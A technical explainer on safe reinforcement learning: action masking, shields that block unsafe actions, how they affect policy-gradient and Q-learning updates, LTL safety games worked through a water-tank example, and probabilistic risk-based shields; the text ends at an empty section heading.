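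Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, consider machines whose controllers reject forbidden commands, so that the agent learns nothing from its mistakes. They add a separate safety loss to the update of a deep Q-network instead of changing the reward. Their network ran into the constraints less often during training than the standard network and came close to an optimal policy sooner.

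### Corrections to steering and acceleration

Penalties have a further use when actions are numbers. In the driving example, the guard turns every command above −2 m/s² into −2, so proposals of 1, 0 and −1 all earn the same reward. If braking at 3 m/s² would be better, a policy that proposes 1 cannot learn this, because gradient methods learn from the effects of small changes and a small change to its proposal has no effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

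The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as w(u − u′)², where u is the proposed command, u′ is the executed one and w is a weight. For the three proposals, the penalties are 9w, 4w and w. Because the penalty shrinks as proposals get closer to the permitted range, the policy can learn to move back to that range, where differences in the real reward can guide further learning.

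Markgraf and colleagues also compare two ways to fit such a correction into the learner. The first treats it as part of the environment, so the learner observes only its results. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it. They prove that the optimal value is the same in both cases. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, those that evaluate an action by comparing its outcome with a learned value of the state, even the individual updates are identical.

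For deterministic policies, the learning update depends on whether the correction is part of the policy or the environment. If it is part of the policy, its derivative in the blocked direction is exactly zero. If it is part of the environment, the learner relies on a neural network's estimate of the values, which may be imprecise enough to keep some slope in that direction. Consistent with this analysis, aliasing did more harm in the experiments when the correction was part of the policy. With a suitable penalty, however, correcting within the policy could perform as well as or better than correcting in the environment.

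### Removing the shield after training

Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training, whichever reward the rejected action gets. If rejected actions get the reward of the safe actions that replace them, the final policy may well choose unsafe actions, since the shield has always replaced them during training. Punishing rejected actions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the agent may not have tried every unsafe action in every state, and a neural network's estimates can be wrong even for those it has tried.

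A preemptive shield must also stay on, because the agent gets no information about the actions it never sees. A table keeps their initial values, and a network gives them whatever values result from its other training. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) describe this as a weakness of masks in factory scheduling, where an agent trained with a mask continues to depend on it. They therefore also test a variant that lowers the scores of invalid actions during training, so that the network itself learns to avoid them.

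An agent can continue to behave well without the shield, as happened when Sharifi and colleagues switched off their rules for lane changes, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The gradient of a masked policy

For policy gradient methods, the mask changes the update itself. Huang and Ontañón show how in their example with four equally likely actions, each of which earns a reward of 1. When the agent samples action 0, the gradient of log π(a₀) is 1 − π(a₀) for that action's own score and −π(aᵢ) for the score of every other action i. Without a mask, this gives the values from the first section:

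[0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]

Now suppose action 2 is invalid. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. Its probability becomes zero for all practical purposes and the other three rise to 0.33 each. If the agent again samples action 0, the gradient is

[0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]

The zero appears because the mask replaces the score of action 2 with a constant. Changing the original score no longer affects any probability, so the update does not change it.

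This matters more in a neural network, where the same parameters produce the scores in every state. If an unmasked agent lowers its score for "go east" after walking into a wall, the score may also fall in rooms that do have an eastern exit. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that updates on invalid actions spread through shared features and exponentially suppress valid actions in states the agent has not yet visited. With a correct mask, the agent never samples an invalid action, so these updates do not occur.

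The policy gradient theorem, which justifies algorithms such as REINFORCE, still applies even though the mask comes from outside the network. The theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the parameters θ, and Huang and Ontañón prove that they are. In any given state, the mask either leaves each score as it is or replaces it with a constant. Both are differentiable functions, and so is the softmax that follows. The gradient, including its zero for the blocked action's score, is therefore the true policy gradient of the masked policy.

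The proof still holds if the mask changes from state to state, but the mask must not depend on θ. Even a true gradient does not guarantee the best possible policy. It only gives the direction of improvement from the current policy, so a neural network can still end up at a local optimum.

### Sampling from one policy and updating another

A small programming choice can undo this result. The program may sample actions from the masked probabilities but compute the gradient from the original scores, as though no mask existed. In the example, the agent would choose among three actions and then apply [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. Huang and Ontañón call this naive invalid action masking. (The "naive" record in the table above is something else. It pairs the proposed action with the policy that proposed it, so there is no mismatch.)

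A post-posed shield can produce the same error if it rejects proposed actions until one passes and the learner records the accepted action as an ordinary sample from its own policy. Repeated rejection gives the permitted actions the same probabilities as a mask would, but the learner's update does not account for the rejections.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can end in a suboptimal policy. The agent explores with the shielded policy π⁺ but updates the unshielded policy π. It can learn about one policy from the actions of another only if the exploring policy has some chance of taking every action that the updated policy might take, so π(a | s) > 0 must imply π⁺(a | s) > 0. A shield violates this condition by design, since softmax gives the blocked action some probability and the shield gives it none.

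A small example shows the damage. Let action A earn −1 and action B earn −2, let the shield block a third action X, and let all three scores start equal. With the shield, A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and the average reward J is −1.5. Without it, each of the three has a probability of 0.33. Under the mismatched update, the average change in an action's score is proportional to

pr − qJ

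where r is the action's reward, p its probability with the shield and q its probability without. This gives 0 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.5 for X. The score of X rises although the agent never takes it, because the negative rewards push probability away from the actions it does take.

During training, X absorbs nearly all of the unshielded probability, so q approaches zero for A and B. Their scores then change by −p for A and −2p for B. These changes are equal when A has a shielded probability of 2/3 and B has 1/3, so the policy stays there and the agent keeps choosing B, the worse action, one time in three. The correct gradient, which uses p in both places, starts with +0.25 for A, −0.25 for B and 0 for X, and keeps shifting probability to A.

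Most modern policy gradient algorithms subtract an estimate of the average return before they update, which reduces the error considerably. In the example, subtracting −1.5 turns the rewards into +0.5 and −0.5. Their average is zero, so the term with q vanishes and the mismatched update equals the correct one. This may be why agents trained with naive masking still learned in Huang and Ontañón's games. But the term vanishes completely only if the estimate is accurate and the executed actions follow the renormalised policy. A shield that substitutes random actions violates the second condition. Krasowski and colleagues found that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, learned clearly worse on the quadrotor when it recorded the executed action after a replacement.

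The direct fix is to replace log π with log π⁺ in the update. With a mask of zeros and ones, this gives Huang and Ontañón's masked gradient. Yang and colleagues build the same correction into a differentiable shield that also handles probabilities. They argue from the policy gradient theorem that learning converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect.

### The next action in Q-learning

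In Q-learning, the target adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action, so a shielded implementation has to specify whether blocked actions count. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the best permitted action in the next state is worth 2. The shield blocks another action there, which still has its initial value of 5 because the agent has never tried it. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if only permitted actions count, and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if all actions do.

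Masking the choice of action does not correct this. Say the agent can also go to a different room, where the best permitted action is worth 3 and nothing is blocked. That room gives a target of 2.7, which is higher than the first room's correct target of 1.8 but lower than the 4.5 the update uses. The agent therefore keeps going to the worse room for an action it will never be allowed to take. Experience cannot lower the 5, because only taking the blocked action would do so, and the shield prevents that.

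The error is easy to overlook in a game with positive rewards and initial values of zero, because the blocked action rarely has the highest value. If every step instead gives a reward of −1, the blocked action's initial value of zero is higher than any realistic value, and the error is obvious immediately. A neural network has no fixed initial values, so its estimates for blocked actions can drift up or down.

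Another solution is to credit the blocked action with its replacement's reward. The agent may then propose the blocked action, whose value falls from 5 towards the replacement's value of at most 2. An ordinary maximum over all actions is then correct in the long run. Krasowski and colleagues cite a matching result by Gros and colleagues, who found that Q-learning needs no change if the learner records the proposed action. The maximum must exclude blocked actions when they get no updates of their own.

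Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, put the restriction into the update itself:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over permitted a′ only

A counterexample shows that ordinary Q-learning can miss the best safe route if unsafe actions are masked only after training. At a first junction, the agent can take a safe road worth 2 or go on to a second junction, where one road is worth 3 but crosses an unsafe state and the other is safe and worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning assigns the second junction a value of 3, so the agent goes there. The mask then blocks the unsafe road, and the agent has to take the road worth 1. If the learning update instead takes its maximum over safe actions only, the second junction is worth 1, and the agent takes the road worth 2 at the first junction.

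In this case the unrestricted learner goes wrong even though its estimate is accurate. The unsafe road is worth 3, but the agent will never collect that reward. Better exploration or more careful initial values would not help.

Kalweit and colleagues extended the example with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches. They compared the restricted update with Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. The restricted learner needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. It needs the permitted actions for both the current state and the next one, so a deep Q-network that learns from stored transitions must also store the next state's mask or recompute it for every update.

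Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, apply the same principle to a mask that covers parts of the reward and leaves all actions available. Their agent plays Coup, a card game in which players may bluff about their cards, and keeps separate value estimates for winning, challenging, lying and baiting opponents. The mask gives each part of the reward a weight, and a weight of 0 for lying makes the agent ignore any reward for a successful lie.

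Suppose the next move could be a bluff, worth 4 for winning and 2 for lying, or an honest move, worth 5 for winning and 0 for lying. The unmasked agent counts both values and prefers the bluff, 6 to 5, but the masked agent counts only winning and prefers the honest move, 5 to 4. The masked agent's update must use the honest move's values, since that is the move it will make. Keane and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of the estimates converges to the optimal value if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards and weights are bounded, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each state and action, the step sizes must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The theorem does not cover the separate estimates for parts with a weight of 0.

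Keane and colleagues also change the mask after training, and report that this suppressed lying without making the agent play badly. Kalweit and colleagues' counterexample shows that this cannot always work, because the stored values were learned for an agent that follows the old mask in later moves.

### When shielded learning converges

Alshiekh and colleagues settle the question of convergence by combining the shield and the environment into one larger Markov decision process, the product MDP. Each of its states consists of a state of the environment and a state of the shield. With a preemptive shield, the blocked actions are simply missing. With a post-posed shield they remain, but they have the effects of their replacements. Krasowski and colleagues write this out. If the shield replaces a blocked action a with action b with probability ρ(b | s), the new transition probabilities and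 rewards are

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

r′(s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) r(s, b)

If the shield replaces every attempt to go east with a move north or south, chosen with equal probability, then for the learner "east" is an action that leads north half the time and south half the time. The product of the environment and the shield is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here. The same argument applies to Q-learning with a preemptive shield if the maximum is taken only over allowed actions, because this is ordinary Q-learning on the process without the blocked actions.

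The argument requires the learner to observe the shield's state. For example, a rule might require a valve to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield must then track when the valve last moved, and it blocks "close" at one moment and allows it at another, even if the water level is the same. For a learner that observes only the water level, the same action in the same state has different effects depending on the past, which violates the Markov property. Post-posed shields have the advantage of keeping a learner safe even if it has no information about the shield, but the argument may no longer apply to such a learner. If the rule depends only on the present state, as in "never enter this cell", and the shield can read everything it needs from that state, the shield has no memory and the learner doesn't need the extra information.

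Replacement actions must also follow a fixed distribution, which may depend on the states of the environment and the shield and on the agent's ranked list, but not on time. The retry loop in Coin-Collector shows how a program could break this condition. It replaces a rejected action with the learner's own next choice, which changes as the Q-values change. If the learner credited the rejected action with the result, the effect of that action would therefore change during training. But the loop is equivalent to a mask, and the proof applies, if the learner updates only the executed action and takes the maximum over allowed actions only.

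The same argument implies that all the shielded agents in the grid world with the opponent, including those with penalties or a single candidate, should eventually have found the optimal path. They did not, so either their training was too short or the learner was missing part of the state. The argument also applies only to the best policy the shield permits. If the shield blocks a harmless shortcut, the agent converges to the best detour. Finally, the argument only preserves guarantees that the learning algorithm already has, and deep Q-networks have few.

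The argument does not cover rules that change during training, such as those in a logical neural network that adjusts its weights while the agent plays. It also does not cover constraints like "fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds", which Kalweit and colleagues study. Whether a lane change is permitted now depends on what the current policy would do over the next ten seconds, so the mask changes with the policy. For such constraints, they prove that policy iteration, which uses known transition probabilities, converges, and they leave the theory of learning from experience to future work.

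## Rules about the future: computing which actions stay safe

The filter for lane changes and the ban on revisiting rooms depend only on what is true when the agent chooses an action. A rule such as "never drive over the cliff" also depends on what can happen afterwards. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 39 metres from the edge, it is still on the road and has not broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time. A shield that checked only for the cliff edge would block nothing until the last moment, when no action could prevent the fall.

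An engineer can work out the braking distance for one car and one cliff and write it into a rule by hand. Alshiekh and colleagues automated this work. Their program takes a rule about the future and a rough model of the environment, and computes for every situation which actions leave the agent able to keep the rule forever. It does this before training, so the shield only has to look up the answer once training starts.

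### Linear temporal logic

To give such a rule to a program, a designer needs a language that can refer to later moments. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, adds operators for time to AND, OR, NOT and IMPLIES. Its formulas describe a trace, which is an endless sequence of steps. Every proposition is either true or false at each step.

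| Operator | Written | True now if |
|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p is true at the next step |
| always | G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| eventually | F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| until | p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

The operators can be nested. "G (amber IMPLIES X brake)" means that whenever the light is amber, the car brakes one step later.

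Shields of this kind enforce safety properties, which forbid something bad. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give an exact definition. They treat a property P as the set of traces that satisfy it. P is a safety property if every trace σ that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation β can repair:

if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σ₀…σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

The rule that a tank must never overflow passes this test, because once the tank overflows, the rule is broken whatever happens next. The rule "eventually reach the goal" fails it, because the agent could still reach the goal after any number of steps. Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued in some way that satisfies it.

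An "until" rule combines safety and liveness. "Stay slow until the road is clear" forbids speeding up before the road is clear (safety) and requires the road to clear eventually (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can always split a rule and give the shield the safety part, although for a pure liveness property that part forbids nothing.

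Liveness is hard for a shield to enforce because there is no definite moment when it must intervene. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that any intervention may come too early, since the agent might have reached the goal on its own a little later. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property because any violation is clear once the 30 minutes are up. A shield can also help indirectly by blocking actions that put the goal out of reach, such as draining a delivery drone's battery halfway to its destination. The agent must still find the goal itself, for example through ε-greedy exploration, which eventually tries every permitted action.

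### The specification automaton

Some rules about time require only a memory of earlier steps. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which introduced shields for hardware, uses the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A truth table of the present signals can enforce these rules. But green must also never pass from one road to the other without a step in between when both lights are red. Whether the farm road's light may turn green therefore depends on the previous step, which the truth table does not include.

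Bloem and colleagues therefore describe the rules with an automaton, a machine that is in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to what it reads. Their automaton has one state for each legal display (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state that it enters when any rule is broken.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the same device, a specification automaton, for learning agents. At every step, it reads the current observation and the agent's action. The automaton is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ, δ, F), where Q is the set of states, q₀ the starting state, Σ the set of possible observation-action pairs, δ the function that gives the next state, and F the set of safe states. A trace obeys the rule if and only if the automaton never leaves F. Known algorithms can build the automaton from any LTL formula that expresses a safety property, so the designer does not have to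 draw it by hand.

### A coarse model of the environment

The automaton tracks what has happened so far. To anticipate what could happen next, the shield also needs a model of how the environment can respond to each action. This model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, can be much simpler than the environment. It replaces each state with a label that keeps only the details relevant to the rule. For a drone that must not hit buildings, the designer can leave out the temperature and the delivery address.

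The abstraction lists what is possible, without probabilities. It has to be conservative: every sequence of labels and actions that can occur in the real environment must also be possible in the abstraction. Omitting a gust of wind that does occur can make the shield unsafe. The abstraction may also include gusts that never occur, although this makes the shield more cautious than necessary.

Because of this asymmetry, a designer can build a model using only limits on how much the environment might change in one step. The environment may have infinitely many states, and the designer doesn't need to know its exact behaviour.

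### The safety game

The program next combines the automaton and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. Each position in the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. The agent picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The agent wins if play continues forever without the automaton entering its error state, and loses otherwise.

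Treating water and wind as an opponent means that the agent must be ready for every outcome that the model allows, however unlikely. If the environment makes a move that the model rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent has won for good. Without this rule, the environment could win any game by ignoring the model.

The program solves the game by working backwards from the errors:

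W₀ = all positions without an error

Wₖ₊₁ = the positions in Wₖ with at least one action whose every possible outcome lies in Wₖ

The first round removes positions from which the environment can force an error in one step, whatever the agent does. The second removes those from which it can force the agent into an error or into a position that the first round removed, and so on. When a round removes nothing, the program stops. The remaining set W is the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. In position g, the shield then permits the actions

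{ a : every possible outcome of a in g lies in W }

A position in W can still have blocked actions, because it needs only one safe action to belong to W. A car 41 metres from the cliff is in W, but it will stay in W only if it starts braking almost at once.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports a computing time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. When the program removes a state, it checks only the actions that could lead there, instead of searching the whole game again in every round. It removes another state once that state has no safe action left.

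The resulting set of permissions is also the largest possible. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) proves that banning every move from a winning position to a losing one still allows every winning strategy of a safety game. The agent can therefore switch between safe strategies at any time and remain safe. Switching freely does not guarantee liveness properties, such as eventually reaching a goal. An agent that can go left or right around an obstacle may never reach its goal if it keeps switching between the two routes.

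Linear time is fast only if the game is small. The number of positions is the product of the sizes of the automaton and the model, and each additional yes-or-no fact in the model can double that number. Long formulas can also produce very large automata. For LTL as a whole, computing a winning strategy can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods handle environments with billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that their own tool, Tempest, is restricted to small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly.

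### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is

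G (level > 0)

G (level < 100)

G ((open AND X close) IMPLIES (XX close AND XXX close))

G ((close AND X open) IMPLIES (XX open AND XXX open))

The third line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The fourth is the same rule for opening.

The automaton needs six states to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has kept that setting for one, two, or at least three seconds. The model tracks the level in whole litres from 0 to 99, which makes 100 states. Together they form 600 positions, and one state for all errors and one paradise state bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report.

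With the valve open, the level rises by between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by at most 1 litre per second and never rises. In whole litres, the safe levels are 1 to 99.

In the first round, the program removes the positions from which the tank may run dry or overflow in one step. If the valve has been closed for only one or two seconds, it must stay closed, so at level 1 the tank may run dry. If it has been open for only one or two seconds, it must stay open, so at level 98 or 99 the tank may overflow. In the second round, the program removes level 2 with the valve closed for one second, because the level may fall to 1 while the valve must stay closed for another second. It also removes levels 96 and 97 with the valve open for one second, because the level may rise to 98 or 99 while the valve must stay open for another second. A third round removes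 nothing more.

| Time in current setting | Losing levels, valve open | Losing levels, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 96 to 99 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 seconds | 98 and 99 | 1 |
| 3 seconds or more | none | none |

Apart from the empty tank, only nine positions are losing, and the shield's limits follow from them. Suppose the valve has been closed for at least three seconds and the agent wants to open it. If the level is 93, it will be at most 95 after one second, which is not in the table, and at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 after three. If the level is 94, it could reach 96 after one second and 100 after three, so the shield blocks opening above 93.

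The same reasoning applies to closing the valve. The level then falls by at most 1 per second, and the agent may open the valve again after three seconds. From level 4, the level is still at least 4 − 3 × 1 = 1 at that point. From level 3 it could reach 0, so the shield blocks closing below level 4, even though the outflow might stop before the tank runs dry.

The shield must also sometimes force a change. It blocks leaving the valve closed at level 1, and leaving it open at 98 or above:

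| Valve setting, after 3 seconds or more | Levels at which it may stay as it is | Levels at which it may change |
|---|---|---|
| closed | 2 and above | 93 and below |
| open | 97 and below | 4 and above |

At most levels the agent is free to do either, so it can learn how the heater's energy use depends on the level. The shield has no information about that relationship.

Some combinations of rules have no shield. If the tank held only seven litres, opening the valve would never be safe, because it could add six litres to a level of at least 1 and make the tank overflow. Leaving the valve closed forever would also be unsafe, because the tank could run dry. The program would keep removing positions until none were left, and the designer would have to relax a rule, for example by shortening the three seconds. An eight-litre tank is just large enough, because the agent can open the valve at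 level 1 and the level will be at most 7 after three seconds.

### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees for their shields. Correctness means that the agent never breaks the specification and always has at least one permitted action. This holds because the program computes W so that every position in it has an action whose outcomes all lie in W. An agent that starts in W and takes only such actions never leaves it. The agent must start in W because no shield can guarantee safety from a position outside it, such as 39 metres from the cliff in the car example.

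Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the action could make a violation unavoidable. To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that fits the model and the agent's observations so far, and gives every outcome the model permits a positive probability. If the agent takes a blocked action there, it may end up breaking the rule whatever it does afterwards. The shield has no information that distinguishes this environment from the real one, so it has to block the action.

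This requirement is weaker than the one Bloem and colleagues set for hardware shields. A circuit's shield also has to keep its corrections close to the circuit's intended output, so they let it deviate for at most k consecutive steps after a first violation. A preemptive shield for a learning agent doesn't need this limit because it has no output to correct.

Both guarantees hold only relative to the model. Suppose the tank's real outflow never falls below half a litre per second. Opening the valve at level 95 would then add at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, which is safe, but the shield blocks it because the model allows for a lower outflow. Rounding also causes the shield to block safe actions. A tank with 3.5 litres would still hold half a litre after three seconds with the valve closed, but the model represents 3.5 litres and 3 litres as the same level, so the shield forbids closing.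 The shield interferes as little as possible given the information in the model, and a more precise model would let it allow more actions.

An error in the other direction is more serious. Suppose a fault raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, and the agent opens the valve at level 93 while nothing flows out. After one second the level is 96, although the model allows at most 95. The game is now in the paradise state, where every action counts as safe, so the shield no longer blocks anything. If the valve stays open for two more seconds, as the rule requires, the level reaches 102 and the tank overflows. This doesn't contradict the proof of correctness, which covers only environments that conform to the model. In practice, an engineer would want an alarm and a fallback action when the environment departs from the model.

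### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a desktop computer in five tasks:

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | hit no wall; spend at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | faster |
| 15 × 9 grid | hit neither a wall nor the moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | depended on the type of shielding |
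| Simulated car | hit no wall | 2 seconds | faster |
| Seaquest | surface before oxygen runs out; do not surface with enough oxygen and no diver | not stated | none |
| Water tank | the four formulas above | under 1 second | faster, same final policy |

The shielded agents broke no safety rules in any of these tasks, as expected from the proof. The experiments therefore mainly test whether someone can write a suitable model and compute the shield in reasonable time. The models for the two grids were exact, which is the easiest case.

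In the 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Three agents used tabular Q-learning: one without a shield, one without a shield but with large penalties for unsafe actions, and one with a shield that accepted a ranked list of three actions and penalised corrected ones. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards. The large penalties did not speed up learning, and the agent that received them was the only one that never reached the maximum reward.

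The shielded agent may do better partly because a ranked list allows extra updates, while an unshielded Q-learner updates only one value per step. The comparison does not separate this effect from the benefit of avoiding bad actions.

The 15 × 9 grid is the one with the opponent from the previous section. All four shielded agents were equally safe there, but only the one with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path.

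The simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 × 480 pixel area, moving 3 pixels and turning by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. This input is very coarse, but it warns early enough because the car needs only a little over 20 pixels to turn from heading straight at a wall to driving alongside it. Without the shield, a deep Q-network improved steadily but was still crashing at the end of training. With the shield, it learned faster and never crashed.

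In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read oxygen, depth and the number of divers from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations, but scores were about the same as without it. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that the rules cover only when to surface, while the score also depends on avoiding and shooting enemies, which the agent still has to learn by itself.

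In the tank experiment, energy use was designed to depend on the water level so that an agent could get stuck at several levels that were only locally best. The agents learned with Q-learning or with SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates using the next action the agent actually takes instead of the best one. All of them reached an optimal policy, and the shielded agents did so much faster.

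Alshiekh and colleagues replaced Seaquest with a Pac-Man game in the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2018. The agent must visit every field of an 18 × 5 grid without meeting a ghost. Computing the shield took less than 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode. The earlier version reports that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and learned better in most cases, while the conference version reports better learning in every case. The conference version omits the one task in which shielding made no difference to the score. Neither version gives the number of training runs behind each learning curve, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence.

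Newer experiments, averaged over five runs, confirm the main pattern for tasks with an opponent. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone has to avoid a second drone, which is modeled as trying to hit it. The shielded agent had no collisions and needed only a fraction of the training time of the unshielded agent, which eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. Pranger and Könighofer also had an agent cross a grid patrolled by an adversary, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for getting caught and −0.01 per step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary.

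In both tasks, avoiding the opponent was the hard part, and the shield was able to handle all of it because the designers had a reliable model. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the definition of the grid world, so the two match by construction. Their library also turns a finished model into a shield and connects the shield to standard learning programs, which users previously had to do by hand. Outside such test environments, someone still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the main remaining requirement.

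## When the environment model or the rules are inexact

A safety game assumes the worst outcome the model allows will happen, however unlikely. Suppose an agent has to walk along an icy ledge, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a fall. Every step is then a losing move. If standing still is just as risky, the winning region is empty and there is no shield. If standing still is safe, the shield permits nothing else, and the agent never reaches the other end. An engineer who would accept a small risk needs a different rule, and has to know how large the risk is.

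### Blocking actions by their risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, take probabilities into account. Their model is a Markov decision process, and a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in such a model, finds the risk of each action. The risk is the probability of a later violation if the agent takes the action now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield permits action a in state s if

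δ · risk(s, a) ≤ min_b risk(s, b)

where b runs over all actions in s and δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

Suppose going north has a risk of 0.02, east 0.03 and south 0.10, and δ is 0.5. The shield allows east because half its risk, 0.015, is less than north's 0.02. It blocks south because half its risk, 0.05, is more than 0.02. In a more dangerous state, where the safest action has a risk of 0.30, even an action with a risk of 0.50 passes. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move, whereas a fixed limit of 0.05 would block every action in that state. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit, but avoid the deadlock by permitting the least risky actions when none meets the limit.

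The relative rule becomes very strict when some action carries no risk. The right-hand side is then zero, so any δ above zero blocks every action with any risk. On the ledge where standing still is safe, the agent is stuck again, while a fixed limit of 0.05 would let it walk.

Choosing δ means balancing risk against freedom to explore. Jansen and colleagues argue that taking small short-term risks may allow efficient exploration and so limit long-term risk. Because the shield stores the risks in a table, an engineer can change δ at any time, for example to 1 in a critical situation.

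Jansen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by watching the other agents in small test arenas and counting how often each one moves in each direction, depending on roughly where the learner is. They leave out of the model anything that affects only the reward, which made their models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse with service robots, the shielded learners had fewer violations and needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

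### Many small risks

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent passes ten shortcuts, each with a 5% chance of a crash and a safe road beside it. Taking one shortcut and then only safe roads carries a risk of 0.05, so a fixed limit of 0.05 per action permits all ten. An agent that takes them all crashes with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a different small example to show that the relative rule doesn't guarantee a bound on the overall risk either. Whether the next shortcut is acceptable depends on how many the agent has already taken, so the shield needs memory.

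Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with perfect memory, can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their counterexample, the agent reaches a left or a right junction with equal probability. Each junction has a safe road and a road that leads to certain disaster, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the bad road at only one junction is within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always fails. At either junction, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done at the other. A shield that permits both bad roads therefore can't guarantee the limit, and one that blocks either road interferes with a safe policy.

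A shield can make an assumption about the paths the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield assumes the worst, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third kind of shield permits some risky choices and blocks others, for example by permitting the bad road on the left and blocking it on the right. Such a shield is safe, but adding any other policy to it would break the safety limit. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind step by step from logs of past decisions. These shields are safe throughout and become more permissive as the log grows, but they may need a very large log.

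Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead require the agent to commit in advance to how it will divide its allowed risk. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the total limit. With every action, it must assign a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed its current one. In the coin example, the agent can assign 1 to the left junction and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5, and it may then take the bad road on the left. In the shortcut example, with a limit of 0.1, the agent can take two of the ten shortcuts, for a total risk of 0.0975, but the remaining budget is too small for a third. If the shield's risk values are exact, every safe policy has a matching set of budgets. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, which is about shields that receive only the history and the current choice.

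### Looking only a few steps ahead

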